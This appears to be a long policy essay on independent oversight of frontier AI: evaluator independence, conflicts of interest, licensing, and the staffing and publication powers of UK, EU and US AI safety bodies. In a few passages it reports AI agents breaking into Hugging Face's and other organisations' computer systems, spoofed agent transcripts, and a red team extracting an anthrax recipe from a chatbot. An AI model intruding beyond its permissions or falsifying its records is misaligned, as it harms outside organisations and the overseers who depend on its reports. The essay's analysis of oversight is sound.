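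The comparison with bank supervisors is much less convincing. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a hostile essay, points out that a bank supervisor works for the government and has legal authority, whereas Anthropic could ask METR to leave. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early statement by the organisation, says that METR had never meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight.

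Companies do have legitimate reasons to keep some control. A company that shares its most valuable secrets with outsiders has to worry about their security as well as its own. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its computer systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

### Investigating the agents that got out

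Access matters most after something has gone wrong, when the company has the strongest reason to limit it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR investigated unpaid at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 had joined the attack. It also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so anyone who trusted the transcripts without checking them would have been misled about what the agents did.

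This was a lot to learn in six days. Cotra, who worked on the inquiry, says that METR published its methods but not its prompts or code, and thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. Still, OpenAI controlled whether METR could investigate at all. The National Transportation Safety Board can investigate an aircraft crash in the United States without the airline's permission, and it can subpoena records.

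A second inquiry began after Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems in three incidents during cyber tests. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly connected the models to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it planned to work with METR on an independent review.

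Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reported that the company had signed an agreement and had found a fourth incident during the preparations. Anthropic had found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

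Anthropic had looked again because it expected an outside review, which is one of the best practical arguments for such reviews. But METR was relying on Anthropic to collect the transcripts. If Anthropic hadn't noticed that a set was missing, METR might not have known to ask for it. An investigator who can search the records directly is better protected against such mistakes, and much better protected against a company that wants to hide something.

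### Money and personal ties

METR gets its money from donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't have to please an AI company to pay its staff. But METR acknowledges that companies have given it access and free tokens, which it uses for engineering and research as well as for tests.

Gyges argues that free tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment. If a company stopped supplying them, METR could buy access to the public models, though it could afford less research. It couldn't buy access to an unreleased model at any price. Depending on companies for access to unreleased models therefore seems a greater threat to its independence than the free tokens.

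Evaluators can also have indirect financial ties to companies through their donors. Gyges says METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a program at the research organisation RAND. The program's money came from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits he can't prove it. If the grant is part of the $71 million, it's about a seventh of the total. None of this shows that a donor influenced a finding, but it means some of METR's income can be traced to people who would gain from Anthropic's success.

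METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Rules for financial auditors would forbid some relationships that are common in AI safety. The field is small, and someone who has never worked with anyone at a leading AI company may not know enough to review its work.

METR's published record can't show how much these ties matter. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's arguments while agreeing that the overall risk was low. An honest reviewer would do that if the risk was low, but so would one who felt free to criticise everything except the conclusion. The two reviewers would behave differently only if a model were dangerous and the company wanted to go ahead anyway.

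### When the audited company pays

Under most proposals for mandatory audits, the developer would hire and pay the auditor. The auditor would want next year's contract and know that a harsh report could lose it. An audit involves many close judgments, such as whether a weakness is "significant" or "minor", and the auditor can decide each one in the developer's favour, with a respectable-sounding reason, without being asked to.

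Being able to choose which review to publish helps a company even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a safety report has a serious fault, and each of five evaluators has a 20% chance of missing it. A company that must accept the first evaluator's review has a 20% chance of a favourable one. If it can ask all five and choose which review to publish, its chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent. A veto over publication makes this easy, because the company can withhold the other reviews.

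Financial auditing had a failure of this kind. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding huge debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen had earned about $25 million from Enron's audit in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other work, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost it both fees. Enron's chief accounting officer had previously worked at Andersen. At the time, audit firms mostly checked each other's work, and Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review within weeks of Enron's collapse.

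Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and made a committee of directors from outside management responsible for hiring the auditor. The lead partner on an audit has to change every five years. If a member of the audit team takes a top finance job at the client, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year. The Act also created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine or ban them. A compulsory fee on public companies provides most of its budget.

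But the company still pays its auditor. Congress changed who chooses the auditor inside the company and added someone to inspect the auditor's work.

There is some evidence that this helped. The PCAOB began inspecting different audit firms at different times, and *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) uses those differences to compare companies before and after their auditors came under inspection. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits and losses afterwards, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

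The inspections still find a lot of poor work. In 2023 the PCAOB's staff found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they inspected. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, when it was 20% for the four largest firms. These audits are not a random sample, since inspectors deliberately pick some risky ones, and an auditor with too little evidence can still reach the right conclusion. But two decades of supervision haven't made every auditor thorough.

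Hiring by an audit firm has also compromised a regulator's inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and obtained confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included this conduct. An AI regulator that inspects auditors would need to consider where its own staff go to work when they leave.

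### Taking the choice away from the company

A more thorough remedy is to stop companies from choosing their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of this with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

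Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was well above it. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

Anyone with the right equipment can check a factory auditor's work by measuring the chimney smoke again, but nobody can check the claim that an AI model's catastrophic risk is "very low" this way. A regulator could still use repeat checks for the parts of an AI audit that have firm answers, for example by having a second team re-grade a sample of transcripts or rerun a cyber test.

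Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a similar system for the United States. A federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors that meet minimum standards, assign one to each job, and support them with fees it collects from companies that opt in. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to giving the whole task to a government agency, partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions will weaken agencies' independence and expertise.

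This would stop the company from shopping around for an evaluator, and an evaluator who wrote a harsh report would still get the next assignment. But because the fee is optional, the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to opt in, and a member could threaten to leave after a bad audit. New York's law avoids this problem by making large developers pay for the office that oversees them, and Congress could do the same for a clearinghouse.

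A clearinghouse would also need enough auditors to assign. If only two organisations can test a model for sabotage, the company will know that it will get one of them, and both will have worked with its staff before. The clearinghouse could help fund new organisations, as the proposal intends, but training people would take years. Until then, it might assign auditors at random only for common jobs, such as checking whether a company followed its own framework, and select specialists individually for the rest.

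Cooling-off periods involve a similar trade-off. Barring people from auditing a company within a year of working there, or from joining it within a year of auditing it, would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. It would also exclude some of the few people who understand how that company trains its models. A one-year ban covering a single company seems reasonable, since the person could audit its competitors in the meantime. A ban on anyone who had recently worked in the industry would probably leave too few qualified auditors.

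Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It has chosen Accenture, METR and SecureBio as evaluators. Accenture, a consulting company, also sells businesses help with using Claude, under a partnership announced in December 2025. It's far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it benefits if its customers think well of Claude. After Enron, Congress banned auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit because of a closely related conflict.

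### The argument over licensing

Accreditation is meant to keep out evaluators who are incompetent or too willing to please developers. The sharpest argument about it is over a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress when Politico published it in October. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

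Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, evaluators wouldn't need a licence and could certify their own qualifications. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would license them.

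Bullock's prediction is plausible, because the main problem remains even with a ban on payment by results: an evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on its findings could still lose the next contract after an unfavorable review. The duty to report an imminent risk is a strength, since the evaluator could warn the government without the company's approval. But that duty covers only emergencies, so it usually wouldn't apply to a badly argued safety report.

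Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the company's policy ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length and rejects it. Anthropic called the bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it. Cimino suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

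Light rules for evaluators have some advantages. A demanding licence could favour large consulting companies, which have staff to fill in the forms, over small nonprofits that know more about AI. Supporters of publication also warn that detailed standards could lock in bad tests. These are good reasons to make a licence cheap to apply for and to update its requirements often, but not for a law to stop the government from ever setting requirements.

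The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports on a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. More frequent audits would catch changes sooner, but if developers do the hiring, they would also have three chances a year to replace an evaluator they found too strict.

A legislature could reduce that risk without creating a clearinghouse. It could require developers to tell the regulator whenever they dismiss an evaluator or end a review early, and to explain why. It could also ban company vetoes, let companies redact only trade secrets, and require that the regulator receive the unredacted version of every review. Companies could still keep trade secrets from competitors, and an evaluator dismissed after finding a problem could report it to the regulator.

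## Whether governments can hire and keep the experts

A regulator that receives an unredacted review still needs staff who can judge it. AI companies pay such people far more than governments do and usually hire them faster, so it's reasonable to doubt that a public body can compete. Britain, the European Union and the United States have all tried, with very different results.

Strong legal powers don't make up for weak staffing. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American schemes that make companies follow security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The schemes needed clear requirements, a way to check compliance, penalties, and an overseer with enough leadership, money and expertise. When any of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more left gaps in their security.

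### Britain's startup inside government

UK AISI began with a 2023 meeting in Downing Street. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced the institute that November. Its founders exempted it from much of the usual civil service procedure and gave it no rules to enforce, so its first recruits could concentrate on testing models.

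The institute began recruiting from AI companies immediately. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* says it made such hires a key measure of its own performance. In less than three months it had recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI labs. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. These early hires probably made later ones easier, because good researchers want to work with other good researchers.

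By August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reported in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (July 2026) that the institute had over 100 technical staff, who had tested more than 30 advanced models. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in total, but that seems to be the technical staff alone.

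The AI Security Institute makes most job offers at between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for researchers who study the control of AI agents. The job is outside the civil service's normal pay framework for digital staff. At the highest advertised level, a researcher gets a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The government's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary alone, or about £21,600. The allowance therefore lets the institute nearly double someone's pay without raising the base salary or the pension contribution.

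The institute's budget is set to fall. DSIT (2025) allocated £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the following four years, to "maintain current operations". That is a 9% cut before inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices.

The government has since changed its mind. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute but did not specify how many years the money covers. If it covers the three financial years from April 2027, the budget will rise to about £100 million a year.

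The AI Security Institute also has computing resources and access to models that are hard to buy. It advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources, and it tests leading models before their release. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. However, companies give access to their models voluntarily, and as of May they weren't telling the institute's researchers how they had trained their best ones. Reviewers would need that information to check whether training had spoiled a model's written reasoning.

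### The EU's hiring rules

The EU AI Office opened in 2024 with a law to enforce and much stricter limits on whom it could employ. Staff have to be EU citizens. The office also faces pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer he thought this was a political preference and not a formal rule. Europe has few specialists in advanced AI, and many of them would rather live in London, Paris or the United States than in Brussels.

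In autumn 2025 the Office was advertising salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 with very little tax, which is good money in most professions. But hiring took several months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk, who follows EU policy for the Future of Life Institute.

The most senior technical posts were among the hardest to fill. The Centre for Future Generations complained that the Office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after it opened. Both posts were still vacant in autumn 2025, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. By late July 2026 the Office had an adviser, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

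These rules have slowed hiring but not prevented it. The safety unit's first recruits included Simon Möller from Google, Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI, and Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND. But at least two people left the Office for UK AISI in 2025.

### How many people the AI Office has

Published figures for the Office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they count different groups. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 people in the whole Office in December 2024. By autumn 2025, the Office had more than 125.

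Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, gave a newer total when a member of parliament asked about Anthropic's Mythos. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*, reports that she gave the Office's staff as more than 140, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them technical. She answered between the announcement of Mythos in April 2026 and the start of the Office's enforcement powers in August. But Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people on 28 July.

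| Date | Staff | Who the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | The whole Office, including about 30 people working on the AI Act |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | The whole Office |
| Between April and July 2026 | More than 140 | The whole Office |
| Between April and July 2026 | More than 40 | The AI safety unit |
| Late July 2026 | 36 | The unit that evaluates models |
| Late July 2026 | 71 | The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit |
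| During 2027 | About 40 more | Contract posts planned for those two units |

The last three figures are consistent if the safety unit has 36 people and the compliance unit has 35. The difference between 36 and "over 40" is too small to matter much, and nobody has explained it. A few people may have left, or Virkkunen may have included temporary staff.

If the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people by the end of 2027. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a plan for 53 more staff across the Office. Some of these may be among the 40, so adding the two numbers could count some posts twice.

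The think tank Pour Demain considers the planned staff and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number in an open letter, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech commentary by AI Founders. AI Founders predicts that a team of 36 will mostly respond to complaints instead of checking companies systematically. Voss had wanted more than 200 people working on the rules in 2025.

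The gap is probably wider than the 49 people between 111 and 160, because the compliance unit also handles parts of the AI Act unrelated to frontier models and some of its staff are lawyers. But skills matter more than headcount. An office of 160 people, only five of whom had ever tested for a dangerous ability, would be worse at checking a rule-out claim than an office of 40 with twenty such people.

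### The American centre

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (ABC News, 2026). That fraction is right for the £60 million (about $80 million) that Britain had already planned. If the British budget reaches £100 million, CAISSI's will be about a thirteenth of it.

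The Associated Press calls the centre "tiny" but doesn't give a headcount. The centre's budget sets a rough limit. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power, contractors or travel. The budget can therefore probably support well under 40 technical staff, unless other agencies lend people or equipment.

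The centre has also lost staff and has no permanent director. One director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, lasted only days in April. The administration pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute, according to the Washington Post's sources, as cited in a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*).

If the account is right, it's a bad sign for recruitment. Many of the people who can test frontier models have worked at a frontier company, and they have good reason to hesitate before leaving a good job for government if their past employer can suddenly become a political problem.

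The United States was doing better at first. The centre's predecessor hired Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, as its head of AI safety within about three months. The country also has far more AI specialists to choose from than Britain. Even OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

### Comparing the terms

The table lists the three bodies' resources. The American entries on pay and nationality describe federal jobs in general, and CAISI could have exceptions.

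| | UK AISI | EU AI Office | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £60 million a year, plus £120 million over an unstated period | €46.5 million (2025 figure, period unclear) | $10 million a year |
| Technical staff | Over 100 | Most of the safety unit's 36 to 40-odd people | Not stated |
| Pay | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed | Generally capped just below $200,000 |
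| Who can apply | Nearly any nationality, for many technical jobs | EU citizens | Generally US citizens |
| Computing power | Priority access to over £1.5 billion of public resources | Not stated | Not stated |
| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | Legal power to demand it | Voluntary |

UK AISI's top advertised salary is £145,000 (about $195,000), and the usual US government pay cap is nearly as high, so low salaries can't be the main reason CAISI is so much smaller. CAISI lacks money for more posts, and its leadership keeps changing. The EU has a different problem, because even with a bigger budget it couldn't hire the American who leads UK AISI's red team.

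### Whether pay decides it

Governments can't match what AI companies pay their best researchers. Technical staff at leading companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, and a few have had offers worth hundreds of millions. Paying 100 people $1 million each would cost more than UK AISI's planned budget of £60 million.

But a government doesn't need to match companies' pay for every researcher, because some will work for less. According to The New York Times, many of UK AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to do what some called a government "tour of duty". Xander Davies, the American head of the red team, joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold an early investment in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, while the company's valuation was rising from about $4 billion to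 $900 billion.

The institute tries to attract such people by advertising access to several companies' unreleased models, plenty of computing power, research without product pressure, chances to publish, and direct influence on government. The access to models is an advantage for curious researchers, because an employee of one AI company normally can't examine its competitors' unreleased models. The advertisement doesn't show why people joined, but the institute's growth suggests that the offer attracts enough of them.

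This evidence is limited because journalists interview the people who took the job, not the many who saw the salary and declined. The published numbers also give little information about how long people stay. UK AISI grew from about 90 technical staff to over 100 in roughly a year, which it could have done by hiring 15 people and losing five, or by hiring 50 and losing 40. In the second case, much of its effort would go into training newcomers.

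Higher pay would probably still help, and Britain could afford some increase. Employing 100 people at the top advertised pay level, including pensions, would cost about £16.7 million a year, or 28% of the £60 million budget. Most staff earn less, so the actual cost is lower. Giving the institute's 20 most valuable specialists another £100,000 each would cost £2 million. That wouldn't match a company's offer, but it could make it easier for someone with a family and a London mortgage to stay another two years.

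The objection that governments can't hire and keep experts is strongest for the few people who have trained the largest models, since companies value them most and they're the hardest to replace. It's much weaker for biologists, security auditors and investigators, who have fewer chances to earn millions. A review team needs all of these people. A government that can't hire enough people who have trained the largest models could borrow some and employ the other specialists permanently.

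### Borrowing people

Secondments and fellowships let someone work for the government for a year or two without giving up a career elsewhere. UK AISI takes some people on secondment, and DSIT runs an Expert Exchange Programme to bring in outsiders. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits, usually for two years at first and up to four in total.

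Hiring experts for short stays is a good way to get recent knowledge, but it means more recruiting and training. To keep 100 people whose average stay is two years, an office has to recruit 50 a year. If each newcomer needs six months to become fully useful, a quarter of all staff time goes into learning the job. With four-year stays, the office needs only 25 recruits a year, and the share of time spent learning falls to an eighth.

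A borrowed employee may also return to an organisation the office has to judge. Someone on loan from an AI company shouldn't review that company, and arguably shouldn't see its competitors' secrets either. University researchers are a safer choice, though few have tested a model before its release.

Contractors can supply a rare skill for a few months. UK AISI wouldn't need to keep SpecterOps' network specialists on its payroll all year to build Zero Energy. But a contractor's staff take much of what they learned with them when the job ends, and the contractor may have customers in the industry. Scale AI, which built the DualChem chemistry test with CAISI, earns money from AI developers, and Meta bought nearly half of it in 2025. An official who uses such a test needs to understand it well enough to notice if it favours someone.

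### What an expert panel can do

The EU's main source of outside expertise is its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The panel first met shortly before the Office's enforcement powers began. It first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

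A panel can include people who would never become civil servants, and 60 members can cover far more subjects than a small office. But its members have other jobs, and if each gave one day a month, the panel would provide 720 days of work a year, about as much as three or four full-time employees.

The panel is therefore better suited to questions that need a short, expert answer. It could tell the Office whether a biology test covers the steps that matter, or which of two evaluators has the better argument, but it can't read thousands of transcripts. Some members will probably have ties to the companies or to rival evaluators, which the Office needs to know about before it assigns anyone a question.

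### Hiring faster without lowering the standard

Hiring faster would cost the EU less than raising salaries. It could interview specialists before it has a vacancy, keep a list of those who pass, and make an offer within weeks when a post opens. This wouldn't require changing its pay scales or asking member states to drop the citizenship rule.

A government needs to vet testers carefully because they work with models that have no safeguards and discover methods that would help an attacker. UK AISI requires a criminal record check and basic security clearance for everyone, and prefers people eligible for a higher level. Starting those checks earlier would save time.

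Officials who hire quickly can also end up hiring their friends. The Centre for Future Generations warned the EU against choosing "familiar faces" over scientists with experience at frontier companies. The same risk exists when an office hires from the small AI safety community. The office could reduce both risks by having applicants look for known faults in 50 transcripts as a practical test.

### Sharing tools and tests

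UK AISI develops Inspect, a free software tool for testing AI models, which DSIT describes as an international reference point. An office that adopts Inspect doesn't have to spend months building basic testing software, and two offices that use it can compare their results more easily.

Shared software can also lead every office that uses it to make the same mistake. If it mishandles a crashed test, for example, each office may get the same wrong result and think the others have confirmed it. The test questions often can't safely be made public, though the software can. The best arrangement is probably to share the software widely, share the questions only with trusted governments, and have at least one office repeat important tests with different equipment.

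Countries could also divide the work. The New York Times reports that Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up bodies similar to UK AISI. Few will be able to afford first-rate teams in all of biology, chemistry, hacking and model behaviour. One country could specialise in chemistry and another in safeguards, and each could use the other's findings.

This requires trust that governments don't always have. UK AISI's access agreements are with the companies, which might object if it passed their secrets to five other countries. The most useful tests of weapons knowledge may be classified. Each country also depends on its partners' politics, because a partner whose centre loses its director or budget may stop supplying its share.

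Finland and Norway have proposed a more permanent arrangement, an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed the proposal. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU supports it and that Virkkunen wants national AI safety organisations to work together more closely, despite US resistance. A new body could recruit worldwide and set its own salaries, but it wouldn't automatically have access to American models and would need years to build a team like Britain's.

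### Charging the industry

AI developers could pay for their own supervision, as New York will require. Raising CAISI's budget to $133 million, the level Britain may soon reach, would cost five developers less than $27 million each.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees since 1992, when Congress allowed it to. A company pays when it applies to sell a new drug, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. Industry fees pay for about two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

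The FDA used the money to hire more reviewers, and the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office. This is good evidence that governments can use fees to build technical staff.

In return, however, the drug companies got deadlines for the FDA's reviews, and the agency negotiates new targets with the industry every five years before Congress renews the fees. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2012 that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved at that point had more safety problems once they were on sale. Some of those drugs may have been harder cases, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

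An AI regulator could charge fees as the FDA does, but without negotiating the terms with the companies. The legislature could set the amount by a formula, as New York has done, and let reviewers take longer when a company answers their questions late. It should also plan for the risk of relying on a few companies for fees. Hundreds of drug companies pay fees to the FDA, but there may be only about five frontier AI developers. If five developers paid equal shares and one left the market, the regulator would lose a fifth of its income.

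Free products are a riskier form of industry support than compulsory fees, because a company can withdraw them. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body from UK AISI, will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. That may be a good arrangement for the lab, whose main job is to detect biological threats, but an office that reviews those companies' safety reports shouldn't accept similar gifts.

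Fees also can't fix hiring problems that aren't about money. With a larger income, CAISI could hire many more people, but the EU AI Office would still have to find European citizens willing to live in Brussels and to wait several months for an answer.

### How many people one report takes

METR's publication dates give a rough idea of how much work a review takes. Its review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* came out about a month after the report, and its review of the section on automated research took about three months. These periods include time spent waiting for Anthropic's answers, and METR's staff presumably did other work during them.

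An estimate therefore needs several assumptions:

- Three people do the core of each review. METR's October review of another section of an Anthropic report had three named authors.
- Five other specialists (a biologist, a chemist, a red-teamer, a security auditor and an investigator) spend two weeks each on a full report. METR's narrower reviews didn't need all of them.
- One employee has 44 working weeks a year.
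- Five frontier developers publish four major reports each, making 20 a year.

If the three core reviewers work full-time for four weeks, they contribute 12 person-weeks. The specialists add 10, for a total of 22, or half a working year. Twenty reports would need the equivalent of 10 full-time people.

| Time the three core reviewers spend | Person-weeks per report | Full-time staff for 20 reports a year |
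|---|---|---|
| Half-time for 4 weeks | 16 | About 7 |
| Full-time for 4 weeks | 22 | 10 |
| Full-time for 13 weeks | 49 | About 22 |

The EU's safety unit has more staff than even the highest of these estimates. If enough of them had the right skills, the unit could review every major report now, though it would have little time for anything else. CAISSI's budget could also cover the middle estimate, since 10 people at $250,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year.

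The estimate covers reading the report, asking questions and checking the evidence the company supplies. It leaves out managers, lawyers and new experiments, and the experiments could easily need more people than all the other work. Zero Energy took five months to build and tests only one kind of danger. An office that wanted eight people to build and run tests in each of five fields would need 40 testers as well as its 10 reviewers. The proposal for 160 people in Brussels looks much more reasonable once it includes testing, investigations and enforcement.

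A state office could still do useful work with only the three core reviewers. At 12 person-weeks a report, they could review about 11 reports a year. But companies don't space their releases evenly. If three developers published in the same month, the third report would wait eight weeks for review while customers were already using the model. To start on all three at once, the office would need nine core reviewers, some of whom could build tests in quieter months.

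## Whether government evaluators can publish what they find

A state office with three reviewers can't build a simulated company network for a model to attack, but it could use the results of a national team that has built one. An insurer, a hospital choosing between models, or a professor who doubts a sentence in a system card could use them too. None of them can do so if the government doesn't publish the results.

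Car buyers already get this kind of help from the US road safety agency, which crashes new cars into walls and shares the data with the public. They can use the results without understanding crash physics. The comparison comes from an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

### What governments can reasonably keep secret

In May, reporters from The New York Times watched UK AISI's red team send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, presumably so that readers wouldn't know where to try the same thing. UK AISI reports such weaknesses to the developer, which tries to fix them. Giving the developer time to do this is a good reason to delay publication, but the reason mostly disappears once the fix works. Software security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish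 it.

Trade secrets need longer protection, because companies would stop cooperating with testers if the secrets reached their competitors. Classified knowledge is even harder to handle, because the mere choice of questions in a test of an AI model's nuclear weapons knowledge could reveal what a government knows. Khan (2026) warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that US agencies lack usable arrangements for sharing such knowledge even with each other, and that this may be a bigger problem than gathering the intelligence.

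These are much better reasons for hiding methods than for hiding conclusions. UK AISI told the public which OpenAI models broke into its Zero Energy network, how often, at what cost, and with which safeguards off. A criminal might learn from this which model to try first, but not how to get past its safeguards or carry out the attack.

### CAISSI in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In December 2024, it and UK AISI published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, which they had examined before its release.

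In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Chris Fall replaced him. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. It told the Treasury and two security agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. The order also called for a system in which companies could voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before wider release.

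A week later, on 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises its account. The officials, who included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, described the halt as a pause while the government carried out the executive order. They worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

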